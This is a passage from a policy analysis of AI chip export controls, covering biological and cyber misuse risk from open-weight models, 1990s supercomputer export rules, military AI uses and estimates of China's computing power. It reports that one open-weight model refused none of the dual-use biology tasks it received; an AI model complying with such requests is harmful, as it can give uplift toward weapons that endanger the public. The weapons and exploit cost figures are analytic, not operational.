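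In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in July. Both companies described these steps as precautions, so the dates show when they stopped being confident that their models were safe, but not when a novice could have succeeded.

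Trials with people have had mixed results. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere reported in 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them on computer-based biology problems.

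Laboratory work is a harder test. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without them completed the core sequence, or about four and five people respectively. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

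This trial is the best evidence that written answers overstate the danger, since someone can write a plan that earns high marks and then fail to keep cells alive. A large effect from the mid-2025 models it tested looks unlikely. But so few people finished that the trial can't exclude a modest effect, and models have improved greatly since then.

The lag of open-weight models is also less certain in biology than in cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. If so, open models have very likely passed the level that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards in 2025, and whatever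 head start defenders got from that warning has mostly run out.

Defences take much longer. Even with enormous funding, the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were first authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Work on a vaccine for a particular new virus can't begin until somebody has seen the virus, so a head start is useful for defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, vaccines that work against many strains, and factories that can expand production quickly. These require laws, construction and clinical trials, and a better model speeds up only parts of that work.

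Governments can also roll back rules. The DNA-screening requirements that Toner cites came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That May, the administration told officials to revise or replace the requirements.

A superior model may not help much even where research is the bottleneck. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein predictor might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For biology, then, the condition probably fails if H is a few months. W could in principle make up the difference, because experts have warned about engineered pandemics for decades, but warning time helps only if somebody uses it to build defences. At present, the main protection is the difficulty of the laboratory work. That protection doesn't depend on who has the better chips, and it will weaken if models become good at teaching practical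 skills.

### When one copy is enough

How much of the legacy stock matters depends on how much computation a harm requires. At an A100's late-2025 rent of $1.35 an hour, the $1,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on each version of Firefox would buy about 740 chip-hours. Forty A100s, enough to hold one copy of Kimi K3, supply that in less than a day. The conversion is rough because cloud providers run models on newer chips that do more work per dollar, but even if the job took several times as many chip-hours, forty A100s would finish it within days.

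Forty chips are 0.4% of the 10,000-chip cluster. If a tracking system located 99% of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China, the missing 4,500 could still hold more than 100 copies of Kimi K3, assuming they were all A100s. If one copy can help cause a harm, a government would have to find almost every chip for tracking to make much difference.

Even then, attackers would have alternatives. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. Attackers can also rent chips from a cloud company. The legacy stock is therefore dangerous in absolute terms but doesn't account for much of the total danger. It adds the ability to run the largest open models without monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable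 models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse for weapons or enforce safeguards.

Scale matters more when an attacker needs many attempts or wants to hit many targets. The unsuccessful work on Chrome cost as much as renting an A100 for about 74,000 hours at the same price. Forty A100s would take 11 weeks to do that work, and the whole cluster of 10,000 would take seven and a half hours. If the attack needed ten times as many attempts to succeed, the cluster could make them in about three days. The 40 chips would need about two years, by which time the flaws would probably be gone. Scale also matters in a campaign against thousands of separate organisations, because the attacker has to work on each network separately.

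In these cases the relative measure becomes useful again, because defenders have far more computing power in total. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could protect others by running more copies of a model, or faster ones, even when attackers have a model of equal quality. Tracking could also help, since a group with thousands of untracked chips is more dangerous than one with 40 and easier to find.

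In biology, extra computing power mostly adds little. One copy of an AI model can answer one person's questions all day, and a thousand more copies wouldn't make that person's cell cultures grow faster. Computing power might matter more if robots do more of the laboratory work, but the number of robots would also limit the work.

Some specialised biological models need so little computation that chip stocks hardly matter even for training. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the figure for GPT-3. At 40% utilisation, a single A100 could do that in about nine days, and the 10,000-chip cluster could in theory do it in 80 seconds. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool and can't by itself produce a weapon, but Pilz and colleagues worry that similar models, such as ones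 that predict how viruses interact with their hosts, could help someone make a weapon.

One chip is enough for a model of this size, and already was on the day tracking began, so neither the legacy stock's share of the frontier nor its growth in effective compute matters here. Suitable data and biological expertise are much scarcer than 10^20 FLOP. Governments that want to slow the spread of such models would gain more from controlling access to the most dangerous data, or from screening the DNA orders that turn a design into a physical object, than from finding another 10,000 old GPUs.

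## Military use, from 1990s supercomputer controls to AI

The United States restricted computer exports for military reasons long before it restricted AI chips. From 1949 it worked with its allies to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union, and in 1984 it agreed with Japan, whose companies had become serious competitors, to jointly control exports of the fastest computers. By the mid-1990s ordinary computers were improving so quickly that officials no longer knew which ones were worth controlling. The Commerce and Defense departments asked Stanford University for help, which led to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It is still the fullest attempt to work out when denying an opponent a given amount of computing power stops being useful.

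The controls rated computers in Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second), a rough measure of peak speed calculated from a computer's hardware. From 1991 a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 Mtops. In February 1994 the government raised the limit to 1,500. By 1998 a good home PC was rated at about 400 Mtops, twice the 1991 limit.

### Three premises and a chart

Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls made sense only if three premises held:

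1. Some problems of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer, and nobody can solve them properly without one.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
3. Governments can actually control who gets the computers.

Controls on supercomputers would make sense only if some important problem needed one, a hostile country could make use of one, and the controls could stop the computers from spreading.

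To test this, they drew a chart of computing power against time. Each military application appears as a stalactite whose tip marks the least computing power needed to perform it usefully. The tips move down over the years as algorithms and software improve. A rising line below them shows the most powerful computer that governments can't control. Once the line reaches a tip, export controls can no longer keep that application from an adversary.

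A minimum requirement often comes from a deadline. One example is breaking a key of the DES cipher, then in wide use, within 24 hours. DES has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, so a computer must try about 830 billion keys a second to be sure of finishing in a day. A computer half as fast could take two days, and by then the key might be useless. Aircraft designers want their results overnight, and a system that detects missiles needs them within seconds.

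The chart is easy to put into the terms used for AI chips. Let M be an application's minimum requirement, which falls at rate a as algorithms improve, and let U be the power of the best uncontrollable computer, which grows at rate u. The two meet when M·exp(−at) = U·exp(ut), so the application escapes control after

t = ln(M/U) / (a + u).

Goodman and colleagues put U at about 4,200 Mtops in mid-1995 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The first two figures imply growth of roughly 35% a year (u ≈ 0.30). At that rate, an application that needed 10,000 Mtops in mid-1995 would have escaped control in about 2.9 years if algorithms had not improved, and in 2.2 years if they had cut the requirement by 10% a year.

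For a legacy stock, u becomes −δ, which gives the formula used earlier to calculate the waiting times for the 10,000 A100s. In the 1990s, most of the pressure came from new computers that anyone could buy. With a fixed stock, all of it comes from better algorithms, but algorithms have improved much faster in AI. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the same gap between 4,200 and 10,000 would close in about ten months.

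The weakest part of the method is how it measured M. Goodman and colleagues asked the engineers and scientists who did the work to name the least powerful computer they could manage with, then looked up its rating. People who have always had good computers may overestimate what they need. The researchers acknowledged that scientists in countries with poor hardware might compensate with better algorithms, which would lower some of the tips.

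### Where the limits stood in 1995

The team judged whether a computer was uncontrollable by its size and price, the number sold, the number of resellers, and whether buyers could upgrade it without the maker's help. The team assumed that governments lost control of a model about two years after it went on sale, when owners began to replace it and the maker lost track of the old machines. They therefore concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable in mid-1995.

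Above that level they found a group of research and design applications that started at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000. The military operations included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough for military planning. Few applications between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops were beyond what an adversary could already do, so a limit anywhere in that range would have protected nearly the same applications.

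Many military uses of computers were already beyond the reach of any export control. Of roughly 600 research, design and testing applications in US defence databases, a large number needed less than 1,000 Mtops. The basic work of codebreaking and of designing a first nuclear weapon also needed too little computing power to be controlled. Goodman and colleagues thought that trying to stop a first nuclear weapon by restricting computers would be so futile that it would discredit export controls in general.

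### The dispute over the evidence

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies could buy any computer without a licence. A second group, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 Mtops. For a third group, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 Mtops for civilian customers and 2,000 for military ones. Countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

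Then it emerged that 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to review the decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) makes two main criticisms. First, the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. For example, they suggested that a model becomes hard to track once somewhere between 200 and several thousand units exist, a range too vague to test, and they never estimated what better control would cost. Second, they had studied only American military uses, and not what countries of concern could do with the computers, which their commission had asked them to assess.

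The government hadn't done its own threat assessment to fill this gap. Officials also couldn't explain to GAO why they set the limit for military customers in the third group at 2,000 Mtops when their main study had found 4,000 Mtops to be uncontrollable.

Goodman said the assessment was missing because the US government didn't collect the necessary data. The team's answer to the other criticism is known mostly from the testimony of GAO staff in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The GAO witnesses said the team thought its information was sufficient but was less certain about how precisely it had defined "uncontrollable". They also said the team admitted that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops hadn't met that definition. The admission damages the team's case if the critics reported it fairly.

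William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the same hearing that GAO should have looked at the market, which had turned out as the study predicted. By September 1998 companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 Mtops, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that. These figures support the forecast reasonably well, though they count worldwide sales, most of them to friendly countries. GAO found that American companies dominated the foreign market and that China's own computers probably reached only about 2,500 Mtops. It took this as a sign that the United States still had something to control. Reinsch thought the computers' origin mattered little, because thousands of them were on sale in allied countries that didn't enforce American rules on resale.

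The Bureau of Export Administration, Reinsch's part of the department, also announced in a press release that the 1995 predictions had proved correct. But the bureau checked only whether computers above 2,000 Mtops were widely available by 1997, and the study had forecast about 7,500 Mtops for that year. In 1999 the administration called computers uncontrollable only up to 6,500 Mtops, so the forecast seems to have been somewhat early but not far wrong.

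The argument about data rested on a disagreement about which question comes first. GAO wanted the government to find out what an adversary could do with a computer and then decide what to control. Reinsch admitted that the administration had done the reverse. Near the end of the hearing, he pointed out that someone can design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, so an honest analysis would find that selling PCs harms national security, but nobody could do anything about it. He said the country could instead "stay ahead of the curve".

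That is close to the relative argument about AI chips. Reinsch didn't deny that widely available computers were dangerous in absolute terms, but he thought the danger was unavoidable and that American security depended on keeping a lead, which required a healthy computer industry with customers abroad. Still, a government can't prepare for consequences it doesn't know about, so GAO's missing assessment would have been useful even if none of the computers could be controlled.

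In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past." Many military applications used fast computers, but it had become hard to find an extremely important one that a country of concern would probably pursue successfully and that would be badly impaired without computers that governments could still control.

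### No definitive line

The administration raised the limits again in July 1999. According to a July 1 White House fact sheet, the national security agencies had found that "there is no definitive line" dividing levels of computing power by military usefulness. The President's report to Congress that month went slightly further, concluding that there is no level of computing power below which computers lack significant military use. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) points out that the report still didn't assess how foreign military use would affect the United States, and that the government still hadn't defined "uncontrollable".

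The new limit for civilian customers in the third group of countries was 12,300 Mtops. Intel expected a computer with eight of its processors to reach 12,251 Mtops in mid-2000. The limit was therefore based on the computers that would soon be on sale rather than on the computing power any weapon required.

GAO also reproduced some examples from the 1998 study of the computers behind particular kinds of military work.

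| Computer's rating (Mtops) | Military work it supported |
|---|---|
| 4,000–6,000 | Design of strike aircraft; some sensors for finding submarines |
| 8,000–9,000 | Models of the seabed in shallow water, for submarine design; some radar imaging |
| 10,000–12,000 | Global and regional weather models; image processing |
| 15,500–17,500 | Models of turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions |
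| 20,000–22,000 | Weather forecasting; effects of blasts on underground structures; advanced aircraft design |

A list like this can easily mislead, because people may use a much more powerful computer than they need. The President's report noted that users tend to get the fastest machine their budget allows. Goodman and colleagues had found the same with the F-22 fighter, whose designers could have managed without a supercomputer. Reinsch said the builders of the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in the American arsenal had used computers below 1,000 Mtops.

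Some military tasks do have minimum computing requirements, even though there is no definitive line. A code is secure if nobody has the computing power to break it in time, and a forecast is worthless if it arrives after the battle. But there are hundreds of these requirements, at every level of computing power, and for many kinds of design work more power brings gradual improvement without any clear threshold. No single number in a regulation could fit all of these uses.

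GAO reported that in January 2002 the President announced an increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 Mtops for countries such as China, India and Russia. The limit had been 195 Mtops eight years earlier, so it had grown almost a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, noted that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, which would have covered about half of the table.

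If a navy had obtained a 10,000-Mtops computer in 1995 and had never been able to buy another, by 2004 it would have had the equivalent of an office PC, a negligible share of the world's computing power. But the computer would still have produced the same weather forecasts, or slightly better ones with improved software. Goodman and colleagues noted in a footnote that once a computer has solved a problem of a given size, a comparable computer can always solve it again.

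### New problems at the top

They also warned against concluding that all military computing would eventually fall below the threshold. As computers get faster, people take on larger versions of old problems, which sometimes yield different kinds of results, and find applications that nobody had thought of. They recalled early predictions that the world would need fewer than a dozen computers like ENIAC, the American machine from the 1940s.

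Synthetic aperture radar on drones combines echoes from many points along a flight path into one detailed image, which takes a lot of computation. In 1995 the onboard systems could survey a strip one to five kilometres wide, with a sustained computing speed of up to 5 billion calculations a second. A planned drone was to process a strip 50 kilometres wide, at about ten times that computing speed. An army with the older computers could go on making the narrow images indefinitely, but it would be at a serious disadvantage against one that could survey the wider strip.

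Finding submarines required even more computing power. New arrays of underwater microphones would produce about two billion bits a second, and Goodman and colleagues estimated that processing this data in real time would take at least 120,000 Mtops. Linking many small processors wouldn't have helped much, because such machines were only about 10% efficient at this work.

Their chart assumes that the minimum requirement for a given problem never rises. This is true of a weather model, but in war the opponent can change the problem. If one navy builds quieter submarines, the other needs better sensors and more computation to detect them as well as before. Computing power that was enough last year may then be too little, even though the algorithms have improved. The absolute measure therefore suits tasks that stay the same, such as designing a basic bomb, and works less well where an opponent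 can make the task harder.

### Drones and onboard recognition

Most current military uses of AI contain some of each. A drone that picks out a vehicle on its own needs an accurate enough model and a chip that can run it within tight limits on weight and power. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, far too much for a small drone, so drone makers use small, low-power modules. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots and other machines. Huizenga's draft amendment wouldn't require tracking for such hardware.

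Engineers use data-centre chips earlier, to train the recognition model. This takes little computation. In Pilz and colleagues' example, training a good image classifier cost $5, which at late-2025 rents pays for less than four hours on one A100. A military model would cost more because it needs special images and many trials, but a few dozen old chips should be ample. Collecting the images is probably harder than getting the chips.

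The danger in this case therefore depends mostly on whether the system meets a minimum requirement. A drone that recognises a tank nine times out of ten is dangerous to the tank's crew even if the other side's drones do so 99 times out of 100. The opponent can still respond with camouflage, decoys or jamming, and then the side that retrains its models sooner has an advantage. More chips would speed up the retraining, though old ones would often be enough. Relative capability would matter more in a dogfight between two autonomous aircraft, where the one with a slightly better or faster model might win nearly every time.

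### Planning and intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more pictures, recordings and documents than people can look through. The computing power a model needs to sort them depends mostly on their volume. If an agency receives a million images a day and its chips can process two million, doubling the number of chips would only add speed. If the chips could process only 100,000, the agency would have to choose which tenth to examine. With a fixed number of chips, better algorithms gradually remove this backlog, unless the agency also launches more satellites and so collects more images.

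An agency with old chips can use an open-weight model to do its analysis. About 250 copies of Kimi K3 fit on the 10,000 A100s, which is a lot of analytical capacity for a single military command but not much for all of a large country's intelligence services.

Planning is more of a competition between opponents. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a system built on DeepSeek's models to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Chips a tenth as fast would need eight minutes. The delay would hardly matter to commanders with several hours to decide, but it would matter in air defence, where a missile may arrive in less than eight minutes.

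Speed also doesn't show that the plans were good. It is unclear whether a better model reliably produces better plans than a slightly older one, because real wars provide few comparisons and simulated ones contain their designers' assumptions. If better models do produce better plans, planning is the military use that best fits the relative measure, because each side has to beat the other and even a small advantage could be enough. Old chips would then lose value as the opponent's chips improved, even if their owner's plans got better every year.

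### Weapons simulation

Simulating a nuclear explosion requires solving equations about how matter behaves under extreme heat and pressure. This is mostly ordinary scientific computing, but AI chips can do it. In June 1998, the US Energy Department studied the value of such computing to foreign weapons programmes. According to GAO's summary, the benefit of a fast computer depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on whether the country had good data from real tests. A new nuclear state could build only simple weapons, for which PCs were adequate. After their tests that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a test ban left it with only simulation.

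According to American estimates from the time, a full three-dimensional simulation of a warhead required at least a million Mtops. For the 64-bit arithmetic that such simulations normally use, one Mtops is roughly a million calculations a second. A single A100, a chip from 2020, performs 10 to 20 trillion of these calculations a second, depending on which of its circuits the program uses. Its rating would therefore be roughly 10 to 20 million Mtops, or 10 to 20 times the estimated minimum. Although one chip is fast enough, a real simulation might need several for their memory.

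The minimum requirement thus stopped being a barrier long ago, and tracking AI chips can't make it one again. American weapons laboratories nevertheless keep buying larger computers. El Capitan, their newest, has the sustained speed of at least 90,000 A100s, and its users study questions such as how warheads change as they age. The Stanford team expected this pattern, with bigger problems appearing at the high end of computing power. El Capitan's lead matters very little to a country that only wants a weapon that works, but it might matter to one that wants to design advanced warheads without testing them.

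Counting in H100-equivalents is particularly misleading here, since the unit measures speed at low precision and some of the newest chips are slower than older ones at 64-bit calculations. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, does just over one trillion 64-bit calculations a second, about a tenth of the A100's speed, so a weapons designer might well prefer the A100. Goodman and colleagues similarly complained that the Mtops measure implied that two computers with the same rating were equally good for every purpose.

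### Military cyber operations

Military hackers can do anything that criminals can, but an army may also want to keep an attack ready for a war that starts on an unknown date, which is difficult because the opponent keeps updating its software.

The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues gives a rough idea of the compute needed. At about 740 A100-hours per exploit, maintaining a current exploit for a program that updates every week would occupy between four and five A100s all year. Doing this for 100 such programs would occupy about 440 A100s, and the 10,000 A100s could keep up with more than 2,000 programs. Harder targets could take far more compute or prove impossible to exploit.

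This makes a large stock of old chips more valuable to a military than to a criminal who needs to succeed only once. But the 740-hour figure also depends on the defender. If the other side uses better models to find and fix its flaws first, the work could take 7,400 hours, or there might be no flaws left to find. A minimum level of capability is enough to break into a neglected power station, but success against another country's best-defended military networks depends on whose models find the flaws sooner, and the side with old chips is likely to fall behind.

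### Older Nvidia chips in the Chinese military

China's military publishes records of some of its purchases. CSET researchers identified 97 individual AI chips in records from 2020. Nearly all were designed by American companies, including Nvidia. All of these orders came before the 2022 export controls.

Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities continued to buy or request restricted Nvidia chips, according to tender documents that Reuters reported on in January 2024. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US sanctions for its military ties, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. A military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024. In October 2025 Reuters found recent patents and papers in which researchers at military institutions described using A100s, but it couldn't establish whether those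 chips had reached China before or after the restrictions.

These are very small numbers of chips. Six A100s would need about 240 years to do the training computation of Kimi K2.5, but they could train a recognition model for drones in hours or days, and adapt a small open-weight model to military documents. The public records are therefore consistent with uses that need few chips. They can't reveal much about larger uses, because a military with a big secret cluster probably wouldn't advertise for the chips.

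Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that China's military doesn't need Nvidia's chips because the country already has plenty of computing capacity, and that the military couldn't rely on a product the United States might cut off at any time. In response to the October 2025 report, Nvidia said that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't make anything new possible, and that restricted chips are no use for military work without support, software and maintenance.

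Huang's point about reliance is a good one for weapons that will need thousands of new chips every year. It is much weaker for chips the military already has, which no new export rule can take away. The claim that old products enable nothing new is hard to accept as a general statement, because an A100 bought in 2021 can now run models that nobody had then, and will probably run better ones next year.

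The argument about the maker's support was stronger in the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues listed the need for the maker's help as one of the features that kept the largest supercomputers under control. A laboratory with six A100s in one server hardly needs Nvidia's engineers, and it can download the software. Running ten thousand A100s without Nvidia's help would be much harder, though Chinese companies have many people who know how to do it.

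Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this answer, but Huang could still be right about whether China's military needs its chips. Purchase records show that Chinese military researchers use Nvidia chips, but not what they would do without them. If a task needs little computing power, Chinese-made chips would probably be enough too, so taking away the old A100s would cause inconvenience and some delay. Reinsch made the same argument about supercomputers in 1998, when he told the Senate that they were not a "choke point" for military production. If the outcome depends on having more computing power than the opponent, a few dozen old chips add almost nothing, and only a stock of many thousands would be worth an intelligence agency's attention.

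Even if a government located such a stock, it might not learn whether the military was using it. When American officials visited exported supercomputers in the 1990s, they could confirm that a machine was where it was supposed to be, but scientists from the US weapons laboratories told GAO that it would be easy to hide what the machine was computing. Similarly, a ping can show that a chip is in a commercial data centre near Shanghai, but not whose work it is doing.

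## US–China competition and the size of the lead

Discussion of AI competition between the United States and China is mostly about which country is ahead. That makes sense for a zero-sum contest like chess, where an engine that improves greatly in a year will still lose more games if its opponent improves even more.

Senator Tim Scott opened the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing on chip exports by predicting that the race to control machine intelligence will have a winner. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to letting China's military use American AI against the United States, a concern that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang shared Scott's view and told senators that America must win the race, according to The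 Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

### When a rival's gain is a loss

In the 1980s, scholars of international relations argued about whether countries care about their own gains or about gaining more than others. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that the first concern can lead to the second. In his model, each state cares only about its own wealth, but a state that gains more from trade may be able to use the difference to attack its partner. Relative gains matter when the losses from fighting are small enough to make war a real option; otherwise, the same states can cooperate and ignore who gains more.

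An invented example shows how this works. Two countries each have resources of 100, and a trade deal would raise A's to 140 and B's to 110. If they fight, the winner takes all 250, and A wins with probability

140² / (140² + 110²) ≈ 62%.

A can expect about 155 from fighting and B about 95, before subtracting what each side loses in the war. If each side loses 5, A expects 150, more than the 140 it has in peace, so it attacks. B expects 90 and would have done better to refuse the deal. If each side loses 20, A expects only 135 from fighting, so it keeps the peace, and B is better off with its 110.

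The result also depends on the squares in the formula, which make A's chance of winning rise faster than its share of resources. If the chance equalled the share (56%), A would expect exactly 140 before the costs of war and would never attack.

For AI chips, the relative measure fits best where a country can turn a lead into force or pressure without much harm to itself, and where a small lead brings a large advantage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so open war would do extreme damage to both, which weakens the case for counting every Chinese gain as an American loss. A Chinese hospital that uses old A100s to read scans, for example, does Americans no harm. Cyberattacks and threats during a crisis carry much less risk than war for the country making them, so a lead in those areas is more worrying. If AI let a country reliably find its opponent's submarines and missile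 launchers, that country might also start to think it could win a war without suffering much damage.

### From the sliding scale to the largest possible lead

On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in how the United States would compete over technology. He described the old approach as a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed the first broad controls on AI chips.

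The sliding scale aims to keep rivals' lag constant by letting them buy better chips as American chips improve, as the Clinton administration did with supercomputers. Sullivan's policy aims to increase the lag. This is still a relative goal, since a lead is measured against someone else, although Sullivan presented the policy as a move away from "relative" advantages. The speech also included an absolute goal. Sullivan noted that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and hoped that export controls could degrade an adversary's abilities on the battlefield, which would be useful even if American technology stopped improving.

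In *"As Large of a Lead as Possible"?*, a case study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) judged the policy by whether it had widened the American lead. They found that it had, at very high cost, and thought the strategy was reasonable from an American point of view. But they found the evidence too patchy to settle whether a wider lead had made the United States safer. That question was harder to answer because the administration never clearly defined national security or explained what made a technology critical.

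The second Trump administration first tightened and then loosened limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and in July it reversed course. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get used to American technology. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed.

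This was close to a return to the sliding scale. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it, and it is two behind now that Rubin is shipping. But few of the expected sales took place. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators required Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while the Chinese government told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

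On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips, and how many, companies may sell to countries of concern, and to adapt those limits "as technology advances". Nvidia didn't say whether the limits should rise or fall, but it probably meant that they would rise with the frontier, which would be a sliding scale with a cap on quantity. The cap matters because buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, so a rule that only keeps China a generation behind doesn't limit its total computing power.

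Huang testified three days later. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he blamed smuggling on "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after its inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look inside every box. Nvidia hasn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

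### How much computing power China has

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese organisations can use. Aqib Zakaria made the most detailed public estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled or rented by about the end of 2025. The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, started instead from the computing power that China's AI industry seemed to need, and also got about 2.8 million. The two didn't compare their work until they had finished, but Corvino describes his own method as less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

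Zakaria's figure for smuggling was 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, partly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. The table uses Epoch AI's figure for smuggling and Zakaria's for everything else. It uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and a US share of 72%, which is the share of computing power since 2022 given in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

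| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total | US total divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips only | 0.90 million | 4.5% | 16 |
| Plus lawful foreign purchases | 1.36 million | 6.8% | 11 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 2.02 million | 10% | 7 |
| Plus capacity rented abroad | 3.05 million | 15% | 5 |

The third row agrees with a separate Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, although Zakaria also used some of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 5%, because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese makers. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If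 the official was counting 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which falls between the second and third rows.

Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of what is physically in China. They would be 18% of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 54% at the high end. The lawful purchases also belong to the legacy stock, because Nvidia sold those chips before any tracking rule existed. Together, the lawful and smuggled foreign chips come to 1.12 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 6% of the world total and 55% of China's. Without these chips, the American advantage would be about sixteen to one instead of seven to one.

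Rented capacity is the least certain part of the total. Zakaria's median estimate is about a million H100-equivalents, much of it in Southeast Asian data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The smuggled chips would make up 24% of all the compute Chinese developers can use if the low figure is right, and 6% if the high one is.

The United States can also cut off rented chips much more easily than chips already in China. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule because Chinese customers could otherwise get around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, IANS reported. If the rule ended all such rentals, smuggled chips would rise from 22% to 33% of China's usable computing power, even if the number of smuggled chips stayed the same.

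### Why old chips keep their value in China

If the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold by the end of 2026 and 5% of the smuggled chips fail, the smuggled chips' share of the world total will fall from 3.3% to 1.2%. Their share of China's total will fall much more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026. If China added only those and lost 5% of its existing chips, these smuggled chips would still make up 22% of its total. Imports, other Chinese makers and new smuggling would lower that share somewhat.

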